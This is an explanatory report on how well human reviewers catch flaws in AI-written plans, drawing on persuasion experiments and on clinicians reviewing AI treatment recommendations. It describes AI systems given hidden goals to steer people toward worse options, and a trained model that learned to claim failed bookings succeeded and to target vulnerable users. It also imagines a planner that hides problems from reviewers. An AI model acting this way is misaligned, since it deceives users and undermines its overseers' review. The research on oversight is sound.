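Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones, though the study relied on the doctors' own reports of what they had done. Detail about the action helps, but people carrying out a plan also need to know what each step is for, what they may change, and when to stop and report a problem. For the heatwave plan, this information could fit on one page.

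| Step | Purpose | Staff may change | Stop and report if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone each resident every day | Tell residents where to go, and hear whether they are well | The time of the call and the number it comes from, but not the conversation itself | Callers can't finish the list by the afternoon |
| Open the library as a cooling centre | Give people several hours in a cool room | Opening hours, if they make them longer | The air conditioning fails |
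| Hand out water at four points | Reach people who can't get to a centre | The location of a point, within the same neighbourhood | A point will run out before the next delivery |

With this page, the volunteer would know why she can't replace the call with a text message, and that she can ring from the library without asking anyone. The page should also include the name of the person who receives reports and has the authority to change the plan, and whose instructions staff follow if the planner and a supervisor disagree.

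Staff should report the repairs that worked as well as the problems they couldn't solve. If a caretaker moves the cooling centre out of the closed sports hall without reporting it, residents are safe this summer, but the planner may choose the hall again next year. If the town carries out the plan in stages, it can use these reports before the next stage begins. Carroll and colleagues describe an exercise programme for women with hip fractures. Its designers watched the trainers at work and told them where they had departed from the programme. The trainers corrected those departures, and fidelity was high. The town could do the same by listening to a few calls on the first morning, when it can still change the script for the rest of the week.

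## Can a plan steer people without their noticing?

Telling staff what each step is for helps them only if the stated purpose is the real one. An AI that secretly favours one water supplier could write both a heatwave plan and the page explaining its steps to staff. The page could truthfully say that the water points are there to reach people who can't get to a cooling centre. Staff who followed it would give the supplier business without knowing that the plan was designed to do this.

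### Steering, persuasion and honest mistakes

Hidden steering differs from both open persuasion and honest mistakes. A plan that recommends the supplier and discloses that the supplier paid for the planning software is openly persuasive, even if its arguments are one-sided, because the town knows to get other prices. If the planner recommends the supplier because it relied on a two-year-old price list, it has made an honest mistake.

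The same words in a plan can come from a mistake or from steering. The planner may have set the cooling centres to close at six because it overlooked the hot nights. Or somebody may have set it to keep overtime pay down, while the reason given in the plan is that few older people go out in the evening. The head of public health would be right to object in both cases. Correcting a mistake about hot nights resolves it, but a planner set to save overtime may cut the late-afternoon calls in the next draft.

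In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the method used. Rational persuasion has an open goal and offers facts and reasons that people can examine. Manipulation bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Manipulation differs from coercion, which restricts people's choices by force, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are arranged.

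Hidden steering leads people toward an end they don't know about and wouldn't have chosen. Manipulation depends on the means used, so a plan can do either without the other. A planner that exaggerates the danger of heat so that residents drink more water is manipulating them, but toward something most of them want. A planner that leaves out a cheaper supplier to favour another is steering the town, even if every sentence in the plan is true.

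### The forms it can take

The planner selects which options appear. If the draft compares the library with the school, the reviewer may never think of the church hall. The planner also sets the order and the framing, so the same supplier can look reliable in a paragraph about past deliveries and expensive in a paragraph about price. Finally, the planner selects which facts to leave out, such as another firm's depot in the town.

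A plan can also steer people by combining steps that look harmless individually but together serve an undisclosed purpose. For example, a rule about bottle size, a delivery deadline and a storage requirement may each have a sensible reason, yet only one firm may be able to meet all three. Someone who checks the steps one at a time will not see that the plan favors that firm.

Honest plans have all these features too. Every plan has to leave things out and put something first, so an omission does not prove that anyone intended it.

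### Where the undisclosed end comes from

Whoever deploys or configures the system (the operator) may instruct it to favour something. Somebody then knows about the instruction, and an investigator with access to the system's settings could find it. Steering can also arise from training. If developers reward a planner whenever users approve of its plans, it may learn to win approval by hiding bad news, although nobody asked for this and there is no written instruction to find. Third, the model may have acquired an aim of its own, as Yudkowsky feared a very capable planner would.

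Operators' instructions are the easiest of these to study because researchers can write the instruction themselves and compare people's choices with and without it.

### Recommending the worse of two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built an experiment in which one choice was better whatever happened. Each participant decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Both funds took a fixed fee from every payment and a percentage of the final value. An investor who paid in x each period ended up with

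(x − b)(1 − a)G

where b is the fixed fee, a is the percentage fee and G depends only on how the index moved. Because G is the same for both funds, the market cannot change which one is better. Fund A charged 2 units and 9 per cent, and fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent. For a payment of 50, fund A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 times G, and fund B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 times G. For a payment of 100, fund B wins by 91.18 to 89.18. The funds change places at a payment of about 66.7.

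Some investors could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for advice. Without telling the investors, the researchers instructed it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, but did not suggest any arguments. The model found the better fund 99 per cent of the time when the researchers simply asked it to, so its bad recommendations were not due to an inability to identify the better fund.

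The chatbot raised the share of investors who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and cut the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Other investors got advice from people who would earn £2.50 if the investor they advised chose a particular fund. Without any advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund, and the table gives the share who chose it after advice.

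| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as a bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described professional adviser, on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots clearly moved people further than the ordinary participants did, in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser, and the small difference between professionals and chatbots in promoting the worse fund could easily be chance.

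If we treat the recommendation as a plan and the investor as its reviewer, people who used the neutral chatbot had a catch rate of 34.4 per cent and a false rejection rate of 12.8 per cent. Investors who received no advice avoided the worse fund almost twice as often as those who read a recommendation for it and then made their own choice.

The chatbot's advice also lowered accuracy among investors who mostly chose correctly without it. Among those who had paid in enough for fund B to be better, 87.7 per cent chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4 per cent did so after the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Many of those who were right without advice may have chosen fund B out of habit, because it had the lower percentage fee, which people usually compare. The result therefore doesn't show that the chatbot could mislead someone who had calculated which fund was better.

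It isn't clear why the chatbots were more persuasive than people. The investor most often sent just one message, so the chatbots did not need long conversations. Chatbots and people also used much the same arguments, mainly about fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of every conversation from 1 to 9, and the chatbots averaged 6.22 against 4.73 for people. These ratings accounted for much of the difference in success, but GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' messages and may have rated its own style more highly.

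### How few people notice

Most people choosing a book have no objectively right answer to check their choice against, so their position is closer to that of a town choosing a cooling centre. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

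Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the books named by a participant that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
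| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so order alone made little difference, but the descriptions mattered far more. The persuasive chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It added caveats to books without a sponsor or described them in flat, unappealing terms. These two techniques correlated more strongly with success than praise for the sponsored books did, but each model chose its own techniques, so the result does not show cause. Outright false claims were rare, so a reviewer who checked the facts would have missed most of the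 steering.

The chatbot that hid its intent persuaded fewer people than the one that didn't, but still almost twice as many as the search engine.

Only 22.3 per cent of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias, as did 14.6 per cent of those who talked to the concealed version. Those who noticed usually named the right books, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place. The head of public health may likewise be able to find the favoured supplier if she thinks to look for one, but she has no reason to do so when the plan reads well.

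It is harder to say whether the readers would have chosen differently. The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, then revealed which books had sponsors and let people decide again. After the reveal, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, and most people who had first kept their book kept it again. Because the alternative was a dollar, the test cannot show how many would have preferred a different book.

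In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by writing options that were clearly good or bad. Their 233 participants read invented situations, such as someone shopping for a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that might not exist. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. There were three agents, all using GPT-4o. One was meant to be neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological techniques.

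In the financial situations, people shifted to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases when the agent had only a hidden goal, 59.6 per cent when it also had the added techniques and 28.3 per cent when it was neutral. People therefore often ended up with a bad option even when nobody was steering them. These percentages come from the results and the supplementary table. The abstract gives 62.3, 59.6 and 35.8 per cent, and the paper does not explain the difference, but the effect is large either way. In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent.

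The researchers did not ask participants directly about ulterior motives, but some mentioned them in their comments. In the financial situations, 13.2 per cent did so after talking to the agent that had only a hidden goal, and 28.9 per cent after talking to the agent that also had a list of techniques. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10 per cent did so with either agent. Others may have had doubts they didn't mention, but most participants called these agents helpful. The list of techniques seems to have made people more suspicious in the financial situations without making the agent more effective, although each group had only about 39 people.

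### Warnings and labels

One way to counter steering is to tell people that somebody stands to gain from their choice. In Greubel's experiment, investors using a chatbot presented as a bank's learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on what they chose. Their choices hardly differed from those of people who used the neutral chatbot. But they did not know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it, so they had reason to be suspicious without knowing which way to correct. A clearer warning might have worked better.

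Salvi and colleagues tested a clearer warning. They told readers beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and they labelled those books. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The labels showed which books had sponsors, but readers weren't told that the caveats about all the other books were part of the promotion. Similarly, a reviewer might read on the first page of a heatwave plan that the water supplier paid for the software, and still accept the plan's caveats about the supplier's competitors.

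Telling people that an AI wrote the advice does not seem to help either. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5, but people given no advice averaged 3.98, so some were already cheating. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty averaged 4.59 when they didn't know who had written it and 4.61 when they knew an AI had. Human-written advice to cheat had about the same effect, while AI-written advice to be honest had almost none.

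The aim of this advice was open, so it isn't a case of hidden steering, and the stakes were no more than £3. The model, GPT-J, was weak even in 2023, but its advice influenced people as much as advice written by humans. This matters for plans because the people who carry them out sometimes have to recognise a wrong step and refuse it. If a step in the heatwave plan tells callers to record an unanswered call as a contact, some may do so because the plan gives them an excuse.

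### Steering without manipulative language

The largest of these experiments suggests that a reviewer would have trouble recognising steering by its tone. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, how to divide money between two invented investment funds, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques in one version, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other. A comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided.

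The table shows the share of people who switched to the side that the cards or the model promoted, out of those who began on the opposite side. The shares are calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

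For investment and policy, the instruction to manipulate made no clear difference to how many people switched, but it did change the model's language. In the policy conversations, an AI judge checked the model's messages for eight techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, and found at least one in 30.3 per cent of messages with the instruction and 8.8 per cent without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. Much of the influence must therefore have come from ordinary one-sided argument or from techniques not on the judge's list. Counting manipulative phrases in a heatwave plan would be a poor way to judge how strongly it steers its readers.

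The weak result for food supplements is not good evidence that people resist steering about their health. Participants found the model repetitive and poorly informed on this topic, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious. The cards were also unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. The result for investment may have been strong partly because a conversation helps with a technical subject. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so officials in one town may not respond as these volunteers did.

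### From one choice to a whole plan

In all these experiments on hidden goals, the researchers told the system what to promote, and people made single choices, usually alone and within minutes. The head of public health has more time and can ask a colleague. She can also work out the sums, which the investors mostly failed to do.

A plan also gives a planner more opportunities to steer people, because it contains dozens of choices that the reviewer never sees as choices when the draft presents only the result. The experiments did not test steps that serve a hidden end only in combination, so they don't show how often reviewers catch this kind of steering. Reviewers might catch it less often than a single bad recommendation, because they have no one step to object to.

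People also use a planner repeatedly, and a single session can't show whether they would grow more trusting or more wary. Sabour and colleagues saw a weak sign that influence grows in emotional situations, where people were somewhat more likely to move to a harmful option in later conversations than in earlier ones. Each person had only three conversations, so this could be chance.

Occasional steering would be hard to see in the results. Suppose an adviser has the same influence as Greubel's neutral chatbot and promotes the worse fund in one case out of ten. About 82 per cent of investors (0.9 × 87.2 + 0.1 × 34.4) would then choose the better fund, compared with 63.7 per cent without advice. Anyone comparing the two groups would correctly conclude that the adviser helps on average. Investors would do better without advice only if it promoted the worse fund more than about 45 per cent of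 the time. Similarly, a heatwave planner that is excellent on cooling centres and telephone calls could favour one water supplier for years while the town recorded only that the plans worked.

### Steering that nobody asked for

Training can teach a model to steer people without being told to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the first model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

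In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking system returned an error the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. After a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and those who did it were simulated as enjoying it. The model learned to leave out the risks.

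When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to pick them out from hints in their background and encourage them, while giving the others proper advice. A tester who tried it as an ordinary user would probably have seen nothing wrong. Standard tests often showed no increase in flattery or toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

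A heatwave planner could learn the same habit from its reviewers. Suppose it finds that 80 residents are missing from the register, and reviewers tend to send back drafts that report such problems. Training on their approvals would reward drafts that don't mention the missing names. If one reviewer is easier to satisfy, the planner might omit such problems only from the drafts she reads. Nobody in the department would have wanted this, and the planner's settings would contain no instruction that accounts for it.

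The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in commercial systems. The researchers deliberately gave the simulated users exploitable weaknesses, and they acknowledged that some of the situations were unrealistic. The model was also far weaker than current ones. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make such manipulation more effective, because the cause is the flawed feedback, not the method. *RLHS* proposes delaying the feedback, which would remove some of the reward for falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded.

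In each of these experiments, the researchers supplied either the goal or the reward, so none of them shows a model steering people toward an aim it acquired for itself. But the results do show that models already have much of the skill they would need to pursue such an aim. They can make a bad option attractive to people who would otherwise avoid it, and most of those people don't notice. If a planner did acquire its own aim, the town would have to look for it in the plans themselves, because no instruction in the planner's settings, and perhaps no pattern in its training rewards, would explain what it was doing.

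## What has happened when clinicians review AI treatment recommendations?

The people in those experiments mostly chose among things they knew little about, and little depended on the result. Clinicians who review treatment recommendations have years of training and are responsible for what happens to the patient. Researchers have planted errors in recommendations to see whether clinicians find them, and have followed clinicians who used AI advice with real patients. Training helped, but clinicians still found some kinds of error much more reliably than others.

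### Radiotherapy plans written by software

A radiotherapy plan specifies the directions and strengths of the radiation beams that a machine will aim at a tumour. Staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and a planner then looks for an arrangement of beams that gives the tumour its prescribed dose and spares the organs. This can take a person hours or days, and software can now do most of it.

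*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test with real patients at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. It compared prostate cancer plans made by an algorithm with plans made by people. *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) reports that the algorithm had learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients and based each new plan on the most similar of them. Physicians saw both plans for each patient without knowing which was which, judged whether each was acceptable, and picked one. The first 50 patients had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their care. The next 50 received the plan their physician picked.

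| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Algorithm's plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |

The algorithm also cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 to 47 hours. But physicians chose its plans much less often when a patient was going to receive them, even though they still found most of them acceptable. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, told Borfitz that when the two plans were about equally good, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. McIntosh and colleagues likewise put the change down mainly to physicians' perceptions and preferences, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*

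This shows that simulations can misjudge what clinicians will do. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a 2026 debate about automated planning, the medical physicist Joseph Harms notes that several other studies have also found that physicians' preference for AI plans fell between testing and clinical use. The result does not show that physicians find more errors when a real patient is involved. Nobody had planted errors in the plans, so some patients may have received a slightly worse treatment because of the extra caution.

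### The checks between a plan and a patient

Radiotherapy plans get checks that few other plans do. Planning software calculates the dose each part of the body will receive, and a separate program can recalculate how much radiation the machine must deliver. According to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*, clinics have made such second calculations since the 1950s, partly because no set of tests on new planning software can cover every case it will be used for.

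Staff can also deliver the plan's beams to a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient, and measure the dose inside it. *Comparison of dose calculated by an intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning system* describes this as the most comprehensive check of the delivered dose, but a slow one. The measurement can also miss errors about the patient. For example, it won't reveal a wrongly drawn outline of the patient's body, because the phantom has a different shape from the patient.

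Like the plan validators described earlier, both checks can establish that the machine will deliver the planned dose, but not that the plan treats the right area. People have to check that, and the American guideline *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* recommends several layers of review by staff in different roles. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which physicists' reviews found 63 per cent of errors. Adding reviews by physicians and therapists and a measurement of the radiation raised this to 97 per cent. These checks examine different things, so an error missed in one has a fair chance of being obvious in another.

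One Dutch hospital's current routine combines several checks. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes 78 patients with throat cancer treated there over 28 months.

1. A neural network predicts a suitable dose for every point in the scanned area, and conventional software finds beams that come close to it.
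2. A human planner spends about two hours trying to improve the plan. A separate, much simpler statistical tool estimates how low the dose to each organ could go.
3. An oncologist, a planner and a physicist go through the result together, slice by slice.
4. For every fifth patient, a planner also makes a plan entirely by hand, for comparison.

The fourth step addresses the fact that once the software plans for every patient, staff no longer have human plans that would show them if the software was getting worse. In the 16 comparisons, the AI-based plans gave a lower dose to the salivary glands in front of the ears, but they met every clinical goal for 14 patients, while the manual plans did so for all 16.

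The planners' two hours of work raised the number of patients whose plan met the goal for the lymph node areas from 61 to 69, but reduced the predicted risk of moderate or severe dry mouth only from 37.9 to 37.6 per cent. The review meeting then accepted all 78 plans. Van Bruggen and colleagues did not plant any errors, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the meeting would have caught a flawed plan.

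Software that writes whole plans is still less common than software that draws outlines. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 people who work in radiation oncology. Of the 68 who used AI, 60 used it for outlining and 16 for treatment planning. Respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a conference, so AI use is probably less common in the field as a whole.

### A wrong number at the start

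People still enter some of the information that automated planning uses, and they can make mistakes. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would notice such mistakes. They used software to plan treatments for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five. Five physicists then reviewed all 20 plans, with the hospital's standard instructions to refer to.

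Some plans prescribed a radiation dose of 66 gray when the instructions called for 60. The physicists caught 80 per cent of the wrong prescriptions and never objected to a correct one.

Other plans had the wrong margin, which is the few extra millimetres that clinicians treat around the target because patients move and cannot be positioned perfectly. The instructions called for 4 millimetres behind the prostate and 6 in every other direction, but four plans used 3 millimetres all round. The table shows what the physicists found, with false alarms calculated from the rates Court and colleagues report.

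| Physicist | Wrong margins found, out of 4 | Correct margins reported as wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 14 |
| Second | 4 | 11 |
| Third | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 |

The five clinicians caught an average of 60 per cent of the margin errors. Two caught none because they never commented on margins. The other three caught every error, but one of them also objected to nearly every correct margin.

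Each faulty plan met its dose goals for a target that was too small. When Court and colleagues restored the proper margin, the median dose reaching at least 98 per cent of the prostate target fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57. A second dose calculation would not reveal this shortfall, because the software had calculated the dose correctly for the wrong target.

The study was small, and all five physicists came from one institution. They also didn't see the form where the values were entered, because the researchers assumed that many reviewers never look at it. A clinic that required reviewers to compare the form with the instructions would probably do better.

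### Advice that is wrong on purpose

A hospital's own rules determine whether a margin is wrong, but in intensive care, doctors may disagree about whether a recommendation is wrong. The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions tend to lead to good results. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) began their safety assessment of the system by defining four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment.

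Simulations with doctors need similar definitions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin and its records in six invented cases of sepsis. An experimenter playing the nurse then asked how much fluid and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure to give over the next hour. The study compared how doctors reacted to safe and unsafe AI recommendations, which came with explanations. Other doctors had tried the cases beforehand and agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 per cent of the time.

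*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges that sepsis treatment has no established right answer. The researchers wrote unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and had a panel of specialists confirm them. This is a sensible experimental design, but it tests doctors on errors that most of their colleagues would recognise, so they could do well and still miss an unsafe dose that looked ordinary.

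The same paper describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Hospitals would adopt a system like the AI Clinician to improve on what doctors already do, so its recommendations must sometimes differ from theirs. A doctor who rejects every dose she finds strange will stop many dangerous ones, but she will also reject those that are better than what she would have chosen. An explanation helps her only if she can check it against something else she knows about the patient.

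Language models raise a related problem because their mistakes can sound plausible. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors.

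About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected them. However, the comparison group had received good advice rather than no advice, so the difference in scores combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The trial also tested diagnostic reasoning on paper. A doctor treating a real patient would have more chances to notice that something was wrong, but probably less time to think about it.

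### When the AI checks the clinician's plan

Trials with planted errors can't show whether AI advice does more good than harm, because real advice is usually better than the advice in those trials. Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where the clinician writes the plan and the AI reviews it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of its system, AI Consult, in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the system used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

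AI Consult reads the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a concern that the clinician may open or ignore, and red for a warning that she must acknowledge before she continues, though she can leave her decision as it is. Penda randomly assigned about half its clinicians to use the system. For the others, the system ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings they would have received.

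A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. Clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits with a treatment error was about 57 per cent without the system and 49 per cent with it, calculated from the reported figures. That is a substantial gain for patients, although treatment errors were still common by the panel's standards.

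In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the warnings left a red one unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then made the system faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues explain its value, and told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40 per cent among those who couldn't. The clear reduction in treatment errors appeared only after this campaign.

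The campaign could lead clinicians whose managers track their red warnings to follow mistaken ones. Penda's measure counts every unresolved red warning against the clinician, including those she was right to override. The panel found no treatment error in about 32 per cent of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment. One clinician complained that the system flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

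Some of the improvement may also come from fuller records rather than better care. The panel saw only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the system and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where fuller notes would make the most difference. The panel's physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors.

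The effect on patients is much less certain. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the system were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40 per cent of patients. Whether patients look for care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of treatment quality. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

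Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the system's advice had not created a new danger in any of them. Two reports concerned deaths that might have been preventable. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician couldn't see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician did have AI Consult. It had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen, but warnings did not always appear on the screen early in the study, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

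### When a doctor signs off the AI's plan

Google has tested the opposite arrangement, in which an AI drafts the assessment and a doctor approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the medical chatbot AMIE that questions patients but may not give them individual medical advice. AMIE then writes a note with a diagnosis and a care plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads the note and message alongside the full conversation, can edit them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

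One study tested the AI system AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of early-career doctors did the same job under the same rules. The 20 experienced doctors who reviewed the drafts didn't know whether a person or AMIE had written them.

AMIE's drafts were better than either group's on most measures, and so were the final results after review. Independent physicians rated the overall quality favourably in 68.3 per cent of the AMIE cases, compared with 43.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0 per cent for the early-career doctors. Reviewing an AMIE case took a doctor about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

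The reviewers seem to have contributed little of this quality. They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 per cent of scenarios. The independent physicians considered the reviewers' decisions appropriate in only half of them, usually because the reviewers hadn't edited the notes properly. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The edits did not significantly improve the care plans either.

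The review may still have been useful. The reviewers were editing for several readers, including the patient and whoever handled the billing, and the independent physicians may have had a different reader in mind. The reviewers also wanted easier ways to contact the patient, which the system didn't offer. But if a draft is better than what the reviewer would write herself, her changes can easily make it worse. She is then most useful for catching the occasional serious mistake, and 60 scenarios are too few to measure how often she would catch one.

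### The FDA's independent-review test

US law gives review by clinicians a formal role. In 2016, Congress decided that decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that meets them is exempt from the agency's rules for devices. The fourth condition is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this division between "device" and "non-device" software.

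The FDA issued its current guidance (FDA, 2026) on 29 January, replacing a version from 6 January. The January guidance relaxed the requirement that software outside the device rules offer a list of treatment options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will now let software give a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software makers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad options. But a list reminds clinicians that alternatives exist, and under the new policy the software's maker decides whether there are any.

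The guidance also changed how the agency treats urgent decisions, which it now considers under the fourth condition. The agency reasons that a clinician who has to act at once may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to such software hasn't changed, and that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how automated the software is, and that many health care settings could count as time-critical.

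An hourly dose for a patient with sepsis is presumably urgent, but it is harder to say whether an ordinary consultation is. At Penda, the median visit lasted 13 minutes without AI Consult and more than 16 with it, and the system produced between seven and eight responses per visit. A clinician with a full waiting room may have time to read a warning, but hardly any to look up the guideline behind it.

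The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, or how many bad recommendations they stop when they do. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could have questioned everything ChatGPT told them, and the physicists in Court's study had the correct margins in their instructions. Lack of time is an obstacle, as the agency says, but clinicians also missed errors when they weren't rushed.

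### Why some errors were easier to see

The physicists noticed wrong prescriptions because they could compare two numbers. To check a margin, they had to measure a small three-dimensional shape by hand or recreate it in another program, and two programs may draw the same margin slightly differently. This probably explains many of the false alarms.

In half of the plans, Court and colleagues had added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the target areas shown on the screen. The physicists did no better with these labels, probably because they didn't expect to find anything about margins in a name.

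Nealon and colleagues saw a similar pattern with different planted errors. Reviewers most often found a misplaced reference point or beam centre, which the software's report displayed clearly. Only a quarter of the physicists noticed when the overall dose was set too high or too low, but three-quarters did when they had a checklist that included this check. Knowledge also mattered, since physicists did better than trainees when the plan did not properly cover the area at risk. Half of the physicists noticed this error without a checklist and all of them did with one, compared with 0 and 17 per cent of trainees.

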